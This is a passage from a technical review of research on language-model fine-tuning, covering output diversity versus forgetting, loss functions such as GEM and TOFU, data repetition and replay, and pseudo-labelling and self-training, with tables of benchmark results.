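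| Algebra | 0.146 / 0.057 | 75.6 / 81.2 |
| Geometry | 0.198 / 0.101 | 50.3 / 63.3 |
| MBPP | 0.291 / 0.069 | 54.0 / 53.2 |
| IFEval | 0.349 / 0.154 | 74.1 / 89.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.353 / 0.115 | 28.5 / 19.6 |

On five of the six tests, the model lost roughly half to three quarters of its diversity but could still solve about as many problems as before, or more, so narrower output was not a sign of forgetting there. The model got worse on the sixth, TruthfulQA, but this may be because 16 varied guesses are more likely to include a true answer than 16 similar ones. Its accuracy at the first attempt fell by only about two points, from 10.0% to 8.1%.

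Sixteen attempts may also be too few to reveal every loss. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which pretrained models overtook models trained with reinforcement learning when both had many more attempts. The solutions missing from the reinforcement-learning models were ones the pretrained models rarely produced.

### Two proposed causes

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute narrower output partly to forgetting pretrained knowledge and partly to what they call ignorance, meaning that the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. Suppose 90 of 100 similar prompts in the data have answers in wording C and 10 have answers in wording B. A model that always chooses C has neglected B. If it also no longer uses wordings A or D, which were common in pretraining but absent from the new data, that would count as forgetting.

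In principle, minimising the ordinary SFT loss shouldn't cause neglect, since the loss in this example is lowest when the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 to C and 0.1 to B. The researchers blame neglect on overfitting to the dominant patterns in small datasets. They test their account by changing the loss function in two ways, one that protects old knowledge and one that gives rare patterns more weight. If each change makes the output more varied, then forgetting and neglect are probably both causes of the narrowing.

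### GEM and a sharper distribution

For the first change they use GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximisation, which Li and colleagues had proposed. It adds a term to the ordinary loss for a reference token y:

L_GEM = −log p(y) + Σⱼ p̃ⱼ log pⱼ

p̃ⱼ = pⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1/β)

Here p is the model's distribution and p̃ is a sharper version of it that gives likely tokens more probability and unlikely ones less. The setting β lies between 0 and 1, and lower values sharpen more. Training treats p̃ as fixed when computing the gradient.

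Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM is equivalent to ordinary SFT on the sharper distribution, or temperature-scaled cross-entropy. The proof is short. The ordinary loss contributes the familiar pⱼ − qⱼ to the gradient for each logit. The added term contributes p̃ⱼ − pⱼ. The two add up to

∂L_GEM/∂zⱼ = p̃ⱼ − qⱼ

which is also the gradient of −β log p̃(y).

In the example with four wordings, the pretrained probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With β at 0.8, the sharpened probabilities are 0.44, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.08. If C is the reference, GEM changes the logits by −0.44, −0.30, +0.82 and −0.08, while ordinary SFT changes them by −0.40, −0.30, +0.80 and −0.10. GEM therefore lowers the common wording A slightly more and the rare wording D slightly less. The difference is bigger later in training. Once C has a probability of 0.97, ordinary SFT still raises its logit by 0.03 per step,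 but GEM raises it by only 0.01.

GEM slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If the data contain only C, the loss is still lowest when C has probability 1. If the data contain C 80% of the time and A 20%, the model ends up giving C 75% and A 25%, while B and D fall towards zero. In theory, a developer could get the same result by training with the ordinary loss to its optimum and then sampling at a higher temperature. The researchers argue that the two methods differ in practice because fine-tuning stops long before the optimum.

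### Focal loss and TOFU

To give rare patterns more weight, the researchers used focal loss, which comes from computer vision:

L_focal = −(1 − p)^γ log p

In this formula p is the probability of the reference token. The factor in front shrinks the loss for tokens that the model already predicts well. When there is a single reference token, focal loss multiplies the ordinary gradient by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

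With γ at 3, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.001 + 0.0028, or about 0.004. A token with probability 0.1 gets 0.729 + 0.560, or about 1.29, which is close to the maximum. The weight falls back towards 1 as the probability approaches zero.

Their own proposal, tempered focal loss (TOFU), combines the two:

L_TOFU = −g(p, γ) × β log p̃(y)

It uses the focal weight for the original probability p and treats this weight as fixed. If the weight depended on p̃ instead, sharpening would make the hardest tokens look even harder and give them too much weight. Here γ is 3 and β is 0.8. The table shows how far one step of size one raises the reference token's logit, assuming only one alternative token.

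| Probability of the reference token | Ordinary SFT | GEM | Focal loss | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

Focal loss and TOFU give very little weight to tokens the model already predicts well and more to those it predicts poorly. TALR and the entropy-adaptive loss instead reduce the weight of some or all unlikely tokens, because their inventors think these tokens cause much of the forgetting. If they are right, TOFU could make a model's output more varied but its forgetting worse.

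### Variety without extra knowledge

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six general models for one pass with LoRA adapters. These results are for OLMo-2-13B after training on general instructions. Lower Self-BLEU means more varied wording. "Distinct answers" comes from NoveltyBench, which uses a language model to count how many of ten answers differ in substance. Science questions come from ARC and general knowledge questions from MMLU, both multiple-choice tests.

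| Loss | Self-BLEU | Quality (0 to 5) | Distinct answers (of 10) | Science questions (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.9 | 3.8 | | | |
| Ordinary SFT | 45.0 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 73.5 | 58.9 |
| Focal loss | 29.0 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 74.0 | 58.1 |
| GEM | 27.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 74.2 | 58.6 |
| TOFU | 21.3 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 74.6 | 58.7 |
| λ-PR | 3.2 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 62.4 | 39.2 |

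GEM and focal loss both produced more varied output than ordinary SFT, and TOFU produced the most varied output of the four. The pattern was similar in the other models. When a Mistral model trained with the ordinary loss was asked for a funny joke ten times, seven of its answers were one of the same two jokes. With TOFU its jokes were more varied, though one, which explained that firefighters fight because they have nine lives, did not work as a joke. The quality rating covered coherence, consistency and fluency, so a failed joke would not necessarily lower it.

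The researchers take these results as support for both causes, but this is only partly justified. GEM slows any rise in confidence, so it would make output more varied even in a model with no pretrained knowledge to forget. Focal loss stops reinforcing well-predicted tokens, which would also leave more probability for other tokens whether or not the model had learned any rare patterns. It would be better to test for neglect by counting how often the rare patterns in the fine-tuning data appear in the output, and for forgetting by checking whether the recovered answers are ones that the pretrained model gave.

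They made one comparison of that kind, using a single prompt that asked for a whole number between 1 and 5. TOFU kept more of the pretrained model's spread of probability across the valid numbers than ordinary SFT did, and gave less probability to tokens that were not valid answers.

The factual tests are more informative about forgetting. TOFU's Self-BLEU is less than half that of ordinary SFT, yet their general knowledge scores differ by only 0.2 points. If narrow output meant lost knowledge, the SFT model, whose output is narrower, should have scored clearly lower. The low scores with λ-PR are harder to interpret. After λ-PR training on another dataset, UltraFeedback, the same model scored 0.3% on general knowledge. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model probably failed to give its answers in the required form.

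The researchers did not publish the models' factual scores from before fine-tuning, so these tests show only relative losses, not how much any model forgot. Multiple-choice questions also miss much of the damage to a model's free-form answers, as Joshi and colleagues found.

Li and colleagues found less forgetting with GEM. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback for three passes. The entropy of its output was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with ordinary SFT, and its average score on six older tests fell by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with ordinary SFT. But GEM also changed the model's weights less, which could explain both the extra variety and the better retention without either causing the other. When Klypa and Cherednichenko trained the same model on the same dataset, using adapters and a single pass, GEM and ordinary SFT both scored 71.8% on science questions. GEM increased variety in both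 studies, but its benefit for retention seems to depend on how intensively the developer trains the model.

The extra variety helps when a model gets many attempts at a problem. In the study by Li and colleagues, models trained with ordinary SFT and GEM wrote correct programs about equally often on the first attempt (32.7% and 32.6%). With 100 attempts per problem, the GEM model solved 82.5% of them and the SFT model 75.5%. In Klypa and Cherednichenko's mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with TOFU solved 88.0% of school problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 81.7% for ordinary SFT, although a much smaller share of its answers were correct (46.8% against 60.1%). This second comparison isolates the effect of the training method less well, because the researchers sampled the two models at different temperatures.

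More varied answers could also include more harmful ones. The researchers conclude that TOFU did not make models less safe, but their results are slightly less reassuring. They tested Qwen-3 and Phi-4, the two models that already had effective safeguards, on two sets of harmful requests. The table shows how often the models failed to refuse.

| Model and test | Ordinary SFT | Focal loss | GEM | TOFU |
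|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, Malicious Instruct | 54.4 | 54.3 | 61.9 | 56.8 |
| Phi-4, Malicious Instruct | 49.3 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 52.4 |
| Qwen-3, HarmBench | 82.2 | 79.2 | 83.4 | 79.5 |
| Phi-4, HarmBench | 79.4 | 81.2 | 82.2 | 81.7 |

TOFU raised the failure rate by two to three points in three of the four comparisons. GEM raised it in all four, by more than seven points on Malicious Instruct. A refusal is a narrow response that developers want, so a loss function that keeps every alternative response possible can make refusals less likely.

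### Losing a habit before losing the knowledge

In ordinary language it is hard to tell which alternatives a model once knew. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using an artificial grammar. Each symbol has six interchangeable expansions, much as a meaning can have several wordings. Each expansion is a pair of lower-level symbols, which expand in turn, and after four levels the result is a sequence of 16 tokens. The researchers pretrained a model on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol.

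The model had nothing new to learn, and the missing expansions were as correct as the rest. Every batch also contained freshly generated sequences, so the model could not overfit to a few repeated texts. Its output still narrowed, with the share of missing expansions quickly falling from about half to almost zero. Those that governed neighbouring tokens declined first. With three expansions kept, the decline took about 1.7 times as long at each level as at the one below.

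The model still understood the missing expansions long after it had stopped producing them. When the researchers replaced a permitted expansion in its input with a missing one that meant the same, its internal activity stayed almost identical. It also still predicted the next token almost as well as possible when the earlier text contained missing expansions. The similarity in internal activity and the prediction accuracy declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

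Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute the later decline to random drift as small, noisy weight changes accumulate. The time until the model drops an expansion from its output is inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until it loses the internal representation is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the loss of the representation. The researchers saw a similar sequence in a model they pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

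This is the best evidence that narrowing and forgetting are different processes, at least early in training. It also explains why a developer who trains for long enough will eventually see both. But the grammar is far simpler than a natural language, and the experiments do not establish how many training steps a large model can go through before the later stage begins.

Narrowing might also help cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) studies a simple mathematical model that chooses a single token, where several tokens can have the same correct meaning. It shows that training on correct answers in one preferred style can shift the boundary between meanings, so that the model gets earlier examples wrong. Exact reinforcement learning avoids this if the model starts with no preference among equally correct tokens, because it rewards them all equally. Real models have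 many layers and write many tokens, so this is a possible mechanism that still needs testing.

### Measurements that could tell them apart

Suppose a model used wordings A to D before fine-tuning and now always uses C. If A was wrong, training was partly meant to remove it. If A was right, the developer can test whether the model can still produce it by asking for a different wording or sampling many more answers. If A appears, the knowledge remains and fine-tuning has only made A less likely, though that may still be a loss to users who want several ideas.

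If A does not appear, the developer can put it in the prompt and check whether the model still treats it as equivalent to C. If so, the model still understands A and has only lost the habit of using it. If not, the developer can try the recovery test, which briefly retrains the model on examples that do not contain A. The evidence suggests that the model has forgotten A only if it fails this test too.

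To tell whether narrower output is a sign of forgetting, developers need several answers to each prompt from both the original and the tuned model, a measure of how much the answers vary in meaning as well as wording, and separate tests of older tasks. TruthfulQA would be a good place to begin, because Olmo 3 gave both fewer different answers and fewer true ones on it. If the tuned model can still pick out the true answer when shown the options, the missing answers were probably suppressed rather than forgotten.

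## Does training on several different outputs protect better than repeating one?

In the example with wordings A to D, a second reference kept the model from converging on a single wording. This suggests that a developer with a small dataset should collect more outputs rather than repeat the same ones, although repetition can work very well when the examples contain long reasoning.

### The case for repetition

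Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three base models on answers with long step-by-step reasoning written by other models. Every run in the table made 51,200 updates, each on one example, so runs with fewer distinct examples repeated them more often. The scores are average accuracy, in percent, on two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

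| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

All three models did far better with eight or sixteen passes than with one. The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so the comparison did not favour repetition. The Qwen models eventually got worse with more passes, but Olmo3-7B did as well with 400 examples as with 3,200.

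Much of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of them after a single pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. It also learned about as much from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer as from correct reasoning. Repetition therefore probably taught the model how to set out and finish a long argument using knowledge it already had. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest something similar.

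The models showed the usual signs of overfitting. With more passes, the loss on the training examples fell almost to zero, while the loss on unseen examples of the same kind rose. Benchmark accuracy still improved until the models could predict nearly every token of their training texts, and then it levelled off, so fitting a few texts closely evidently does not have to reduce accuracy.

Kopiczko and colleagues also checked for forgetting with MMLU. They compared Olmo3-7B models trained many times on the same 200 examples with models trained once on each of a growing number of examples, at equal numbers of updates. Both groups lost some general knowledge, but the models that repeated their examples lost less, which is the opposite of what one would expect if variety protected old knowledge.

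However, the test compared only the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. The model didn't have to write anything, so the test may have missed much of the damage. The same number of updates may also change a model by different amounts, because a model that has memorised 200 texts has little left to learn from them, while new examples keep changing it.

### Few problems or repeated texts?

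A score taken at the end of fine-tuning doesn't show how long the new behaviour will last. Developers often train a reasoning model again, perhaps on everyday instructions. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) asked whether repetition makes the reasoning less likely to survive this further training.

A small dataset usually differs from a large one in two ways, since it has fewer problems and the model sees each text more often. Sheikh separated the two by training three LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. All three learned from the base model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, in 140 updates of 32 examples:

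- The drilled model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 solutions to 4,480 problems, once each.
- The fresh-solution model returned to the drilled model's 579 problems just as often, but nearly always with a solution it had not seen before.

The training made the model reason more often. The base model opened a reasoning block in 39% of its answers, while the drilled and once-trained models did so every time. The training taught no new mathematics, because the base model had written all the solutions and already solved about 95% of the test problems when made to reason.

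Sheikh then continued training each adapter on unrelated data. The mildest version was one epoch (a single pass) over 8,544 instructions with human-written answers, at the same learning rate as before. Two stress tests used only 20 updates at three times that rate, one on the same instructions and the other on puzzles with bare answers, which reward a model for skipping its reasoning. The table gives accuracy on 221 unseen problems, with the reasoning block already opened so that every model had to reason.

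| Model | Before further training | After one epoch of instructions | Instruction stress test | Answer-only stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no reasoning training | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Only the model trained repeatedly on the same solutions degraded. The other model was trained on the same few problems equally often, but with fresh solutions, so the cause must be the repeated texts and not the small number of problems.

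The large losses appeared only after several passes. Copies of the drilled model saved after about one and three passes lost no more than about three points in either stress test. A model stopped after five passes lost 9.5 points in the instruction stress test, compared with 36.1 after nearly eight.

### How well the result holds up

The effect was consistently in the same direction, but its size varied. Sheikh measures it as extra loss, meaning how many more points the drilled model loses than the once-trained model. Across four different sets of 579 solutions, the extra loss in the instruction stress test was 12.6, 36.2, 48.9 and 61.1 points. None of Sheikh's measurements before the further training predicted which sets would do worst. The extra loss varied less, from 13 to 18 points, across three runs of a gentler stage with 60 updates at the original learning rate.

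The same thing happened with solutions by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. After training repeatedly on the same solutions, the Qwen model fell to 33.7% in the instruction stress test and 1.1% in the answer-only test. Models that saw each solution only once stayed above 94%, whether they had many problems or few. The varied solutions protected the model even though another model wrote them, which suggests that the protection doesn't come only from closeness to its own way of writing. In the gentler stage, though, repetition lowered the score by only 6.9 extra points.

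Drilled versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and of Nemotron 3 Nano, which comes from another family, also lost more than once-trained versions. These comparisons are less clear because the stress tests harmed the once-trained versions too, and Sheikh did not train fresh-solution versions of either model.

Drilling narrows what a model writes, but narrower output alone does not make a model fragile. The base model's own solutions became about 10% less likely per token under the drilled model, and hardly any less likely under the other two. Most of this drop came from the drilled model giving even higher probability to tokens that were already likely under the base model. To test whether narrowing causes fragility, Sheikh trained another model on 4,480 problems once each, with solutions sampled at a low temperature so they contained mostly the base model's most likely choices. That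 model's output moved about three quarters as far from the base model's as the drilled model's had, yet it held up in both stress tests. A large divergence from the base model is therefore not enough to make a model fragile either.

### What a new adapter changes

Part of the damage comes from how LoRA works. An adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two smaller matrices, U and V. If a further update changes them by ΔU and ΔV, the product changes by about

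U ΔV + ΔU V

The same step in V moves the weights further when U is already larger. U was about twice as large in the drilled adapter as in the once-trained one, and later updates moved the drilled model's weights about 1.6 times as far. Sheikh suspects that repeated texts produce the same corrections each time, which add up, while corrections from different texts partly cancel. Nobody has tested this directly.

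Many developers merge an old adapter into the model's weights and train a new one, whose U starts at zero, instead of continuing to train the old one. When Sheikh did this, the problem disappeared, and the drilled model scored 96.2% after the epoch of instructions. Full fine-tuning of the merged weights for one epoch, at a suitably lower learning rate, also did little harm. In the instruction stress test, however, the drilled model with a new adapter fell to 86.4%, while the once-trained one stayed at 95.1%. This was a single run, but it suggests that some of the fragility is in the weights themselves.

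All the reasoning training in the study used LoRA. Well-known recipes that repeat about a thousand reasoning examples instead train all of a model's weights, so Sheikh's results do not show whether those models are equally fragile.

### Recovery and replay

The drilled model still had its mathematical ability. After the instruction stress test, five updates on a total of 160 solutions to new problems raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 93.9%. After the answer-only stress test, the same training raised it from 22.5% to 92.8%. The once-trained model barely changed when it received this training.

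Sheikh also ruled out that these solutions had retaught the model mathematics. Twenty updates on reasoning about other subjects, with almost no mathematics, restored the drilled model to 94.0% and 92.3%. The drilling had suppressed the model's habit of reasoning to the end.

Attempts to bring the habit back without training worked much less well. Adding "Wait" whenever the model stopped too early recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction stress test and under 7% after the answer-only test. A developer who tried only prompts might have wrongly concluded that the ability was gone.

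Replay prevented much of the damage. Sheikh replaced two of the 32 examples in each batch with solutions from the earlier training. For the drilled model, these were the same texts it had already seen many times. In the gentler stage, replay cut its extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1, which is within the margin of error. With replay, the model scored 91.5% after the instruction stress test, compared with 59.3% without it, but only 55.8% after the answer-only test, compared with 22.5%. Repeated texts can therefore help preserve a skill during later training, even though too much earlier repetition made the skill fragile.

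### A skill the base model lacked

These experiments all elicited an ability the base model already had. Sheikh tried the same design on multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The base model managed this 0.2% of the time. A program wrote the solutions, using several methods. The table gives accuracy before and after the gentler stage.

| Model | Before | After | Points lost |
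|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 37.9 | 26.6 | 11.3 |
| Once-trained | 66.3 | 50.8 | 15.5 |
| Fresh-solution | 58.1 | 38.7 | 19.4 |

This time the fresh-solution model lost the most, both in points and as a share of what it had learned. It still finished 12 points ahead of the drilled model because it had first learned much more from different solutions to the same problems. All three models lost the skill entirely in the instruction stress test.

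On this task, varied outputs helped the model learn but did not make the learning last. The task may not be typical, however, because the base model needed to learn to solve such problems briefly. It already solved 75% of them in a small trial that allowed four times as many tokens per answer.

### Surviving later training and keeping original abilities

Sheikh's main results are about how well a new skill survives later training. Most research on catastrophic forgetting measures how much of its original ability a model keeps while learning a new skill. A training method could do well at one and badly at the other.

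In this case, forgetting the new skill overlaps somewhat with losing an original ability, because the "new skill" was largely one the base model already had. The base model solved 94.7% of the problems before any fine-tuning, while the model trained on repeated outputs solved 86.0% after the epoch of instructions. Repetition had put an original ability at risk, although the harm appeared only in the second round of training. Sheikh tested only mathematics and arithmetic, so we don't know whether the model trained on repeated outputs was already worse than the others at coding or following instructions after the first round.

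Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, provide a better comparison of how well a model keeps its original abilities. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, using either 45,000 different examples once each or 9,000 examples five times each. They measured its earlier abilities with five tests, including coding, following instructions and school mathematics. With ordinary SFT, the model moved steadily further from its starting point in both cases, and it still forgot when every example was new.

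In their five-pass science run, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on the older tests fell from 81.0% to 47.1%. Its coding score fell from 91.5% to 36.0%, and its instruction-following score fell from 85.6% to 34.2%.

Chavan and colleagues then repeated the run with their method, Subspace Tuning, which blocks the part of each update that would alter the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. With the same data and number of passes, the model's older abilities fell by only 0.9 points, and it learned the science better (85.4% against 76.1%). Five passes over the same texts therefore need not cause much forgetting. They had not fully tuned the learning rate for each method, so a lower rate might have helped ordinary SFT as well.

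Together with the MMLU comparison by Kopiczko and colleagues, this is fairly strong evidence that replacing repeated examples with new ones does not by itself protect original abilities. But both studies compared few prompts with many, so neither tested different outputs for the same prompts. Training Sheikh's three models again and testing them on unrelated tasks straight after the first round would fill that gap with little effort.

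Chen, Razin and colleagues came close to testing this when they had models write new answers for each training pass. But each new set came from the model as it was at that point in training, so the answers differed in source as well as variety. Sheikh's new solutions all came from the unchanged base model.

### Varied answer formats

Outputs can also differ in format. In *SEFE*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5, which handles images as well as text, on eight tasks in a row. Each task required one kind of answer, such as a letter, a word or the coordinates of a box around an object. After learning to give coordinates, the model might answer a multiple-choice question with coordinates instead of a letter. They call this superficial forgetting, and they use "essential forgetting" for answers that have the right form but the wrong content.

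To remedy superficial forgetting, they convert some of each task's examples into four other formats, keeping the total number of examples the same. The five formats are yes-or-no questions, multiple choice, short answers, brief explanations and detailed explanations. The table shows average accuracy with a LoRA adapter.

| Share of examples converted | Just after learning each task | After all eight tasks | Change |
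|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 41.6 | −28.6 |
| 10% | 65.8 | 46.9 | −18.9 |
| 20% | 68.1 | 47.9 | −20.3 |
| 80% | 63.9 | 46.9 | −17.1 |

Converting 10% of the examples gave most of this method's benefit. The last column overstates that benefit, because nearly half of the reduction in forgetting at 10% occurred because the model learned the tasks less well. Final accuracy, which rose from 41.6% to 46.9%, is the fairer measure.

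The gain was much larger on science questions, which the model has to answer with a letter. With 20% of the examples converted, final accuracy rose from 54.1% to 74.5%, as one would expect if the model had known many of the answers but given them in the wrong form.

Most of the forgetting remained with varied formats. The researchers reduced it further by penalising new changes to the weights that earlier tasks had altered most. Together, the two methods raised final accuracy to 58.6% and cut the average loss to 10.5 points.

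The question formats varied within a task, which probably kept the model from learning to answer everything in the same way. But each converted question came with an instruction that named its format, and the model saw only one correct answer to it, so these results do not show that a prompt needs several outputs. A developer whose dataset has only one format could add others with little effort.

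### The wording of the prompt

The wording of the prompt can affect how much a model forgets, even when the outputs stay the same. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on one task and then on a second, using either the original instruction for the second task or one of 20 paraphrases. They tested each model on both tasks and on others it had never trained on.

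All 21 wordings of the instruction taught the second task about equally well, but their effects on other tasks varied widely. When the second task was summarising Amazon reviews, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 65% lower on the earlier task with one paraphrase than with the original instruction, and 91% higher with another. Paraphrases that preserved performance on the earlier task also tended to help with tasks the model had not seen.

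The best predictor of a good instruction wording was the model's loss on the reference outputs before training on the task. If an instruction already makes those outputs likely, training has to change the model less. This fits the view that training on text unlike a model's own output causes forgetting, and extends it to the prompt.

Shi and colleagues turned the finding into a method that generates 20 paraphrases and trains with the one that has the lowest loss. The benefits were modest. For Llama-2-7B-Chat with a new adapter for each task, the average performance drop on earlier tasks at each step shrank by 0.5 to 3.3 points, depending on the sequence of tasks. Choosing the paraphrase with the highest loss increased forgetting by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the two sequences they tried, which supports their explanation.

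The method uses a single wording for the whole task, so it cannot show whether mixing wordings would protect the model better. If a low starting loss protects the model, adding the other 19 paraphrases would make the data more varied and the forgetting slightly worse.

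## When do pseudo-labelled and synthetic data help, and when do they harm?

Rewording an instruction doesn't change the output, so the model still learns to write the same text. Pseudo-labelling and augmentation usually change the outputs in the training set too, and whether this helps or harms depends a good deal on where those outputs came from.

### Human text, machine text and edited copies

Suppose a developer has 1,000 restaurant records, each with a matching description, and wants more training pairs.

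One option is to collect more human-written descriptions and have a model extract the records from them, as van der Lee and colleagues did. Used as outputs, these descriptions can add phrasing that the original set lacks. Labelling errors affect only the inputs, but they can still teach the model to invent facts. If the descriptions are unlike the model's own writing, they may cause as much forgetting as any other off-policy text.

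Developers can also collect more records and have a model, the teacher, write the descriptions. This is self-training if the teacher is the developer's own model. The student then trains on text to which it already assigns high probability, so training should change it less. But the teacher can't supply phrasing that it never uses, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

The developer can also edit copies of the existing descriptions. This adds new words but keeps the old sentence structures, and a clumsy substitution may introduce a token that the model gives a very low probability. The prompts stay almost the same, so the copies don't train the model on anything else.

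Chang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with LM-based Text Augmentation*, compared all of these on E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions. They kept a small share of the labelled pairs and added text from different sources. For the machine-written text, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the descriptions they had kept and used it to generate more. A program then matched each added text to the most similar real record and dropped poor matches. The table shows BLEU scores.

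| Added text | 1% of pairs labelled | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.18 | 57.37 | 63.28 |
| Random Wikipedia text | 42.32 | 58.53 | 63.29 |
| Paraphrases of the labelled texts | 44.32 | 58.80 | 61.27 |
| Copies with names and other values replaced | 48.63 | 60.80 | 63.52 |
| The same copies, plus GPT-2's text | 53.18 | 64.24 | 65.38 |
| Human descriptions from the rest of E2E | 62.74 | 64.93 | 65.27 |

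When labels were scarce, human text helped by far the most, even though a machine had chosen the matching records, and GPT-2's text came second. With 20% of the labels, GPT-2's text was as good as human text, and paraphrases lowered the score. With GPT-2's text, the model's output also contained up to twice as many different words, not counting words copied from the record. Replacing values added no new words, and paraphrases added words but hardly any new combinations of facts.

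This study provides no evidence about retention. GPT-2 generated some of the training text, but the model trained on it was a small network with 18 million parameters and no pretraining, so it had no earlier abilities to lose. Extra text still raised its score by up to 18 points, so a similar gain in a pretrained model isn't evidence that the extra text prevented forgetting.

### Self-training step by step

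In self-training, the developer first trains a teacher model on the labelled examples. The teacher predicts outputs for the unlabelled inputs, and the developer usually discards predictions below a confidence threshold. The developer then trains a new student model on the labelled examples and the remaining predictions. The student can serve as the teacher for another round.

The threshold matters because wrong predictions become training targets. Suppose a developer has 1,000 correct pairs and adds 4,000 pseudo-labelled ones, of which 80% are right. Then 800 of the 5,000 labels are wrong, or 16%. If a filter keeps 2,000 of the added pairs and 95% of those are right, 100 of the 3,000 labels are wrong, or 3.3%.

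However, the filter also threw away 2,000 pairs, 1,300 of which were correct. These correct pairs are likely to be the harder or more unusual cases, since a teacher's confidence is usually lower on those. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) avoids this loss by keeping every pseudo-label and giving the doubtful ones less weight.

No confidence threshold removes mistakes that the teacher makes with high confidence. The student learns them, and in the next round it may repeat them with even more confidence. Researchers call this confirmation bias.

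### When self-training does worse than using no extra data

In *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*, Shi, Tonolini and colleagues (2023) compared five self-training methods with a simpler way to use the same unlabelled text. The simpler method was to continue pretraining RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words, on the task's unlabelled texts and then fine-tune it on the labelled examples. The tasks were to classify reviews, news articles and questions.

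The table shows two of the self-training methods. Scores are F1 averaged over the possible labels, from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Labels only | FixMatch | AdaMatch | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 20 | 83.3 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 40 | 74.7 | 37.3 | 42.6 | 82.6 |
| News topics | 40 | 84.6 | 75.6 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 250 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 58.4 |
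| Yahoo questions | 500 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 68.8 |

Self-training worked very well on IMDB and very badly on SST-2, although both tasks involve classifying film reviews as positive or negative. A model that gives every review the same label scores 33 on this measure, so self-training had pushed the SST-2 models most of the way towards doing that. Shi and colleagues think the labelled SST-2 examples did not give the teacher model enough information.

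Adding unlabelled text can lower scores. With only four labelled IMDB reviews, one method scored 57.3 with 10 unlabelled reviews and 33.4 with 500. When labels were adequate but unlabelled text was scarce, self-training scored below the labels-only model in 33% of cases on IMDB and 54% to 67% on three other datasets, while continued pretraining never scored below it.

Self-training also depended on unlabelled text that resembled the task data. With 100 labelled SST-2 reviews, replacing the unlabelled SST-2 reviews with IMDB reviews lowered AdaMatch's score from 83.1 to 49.2 but raised that of continued pretraining from 85.4 to 88.5. Continued pretraining has no pseudo-labels to get wrong, so text from a slightly different source can still teach it about language. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) presents a prompt-based version of continued pretraining that also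 beat leading semi-supervised methods.

Continued pretraining keeps the original training objective, so it might also preserve more of the model's old behaviour, but these experiments measured only performance on the new task.

### Self-training with larger models

In *Semi-supervised Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced SemiEvol, which adapts self-training to chat models, where the model has to write a whole answer rather than only the label that classification needs.

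SemiEvol uses three unlabelled questions for every labelled one. It first fine-tunes a model on the labelled questions. For each unlabelled question, it retrieves the three most similar labelled examples to use as context. Four differently configured models then write answers, and the fine-tuned model compares these and chooses one. SemiEvol scores each chosen answer by its average negative log-probability per token and keeps the half with the lowest scores. Finally, it trains the original model on the labelled questions and the answers it kept.

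The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of exam questions.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Labels only | SemiEvol without the filter | SemiEvol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.4 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 50.3 |
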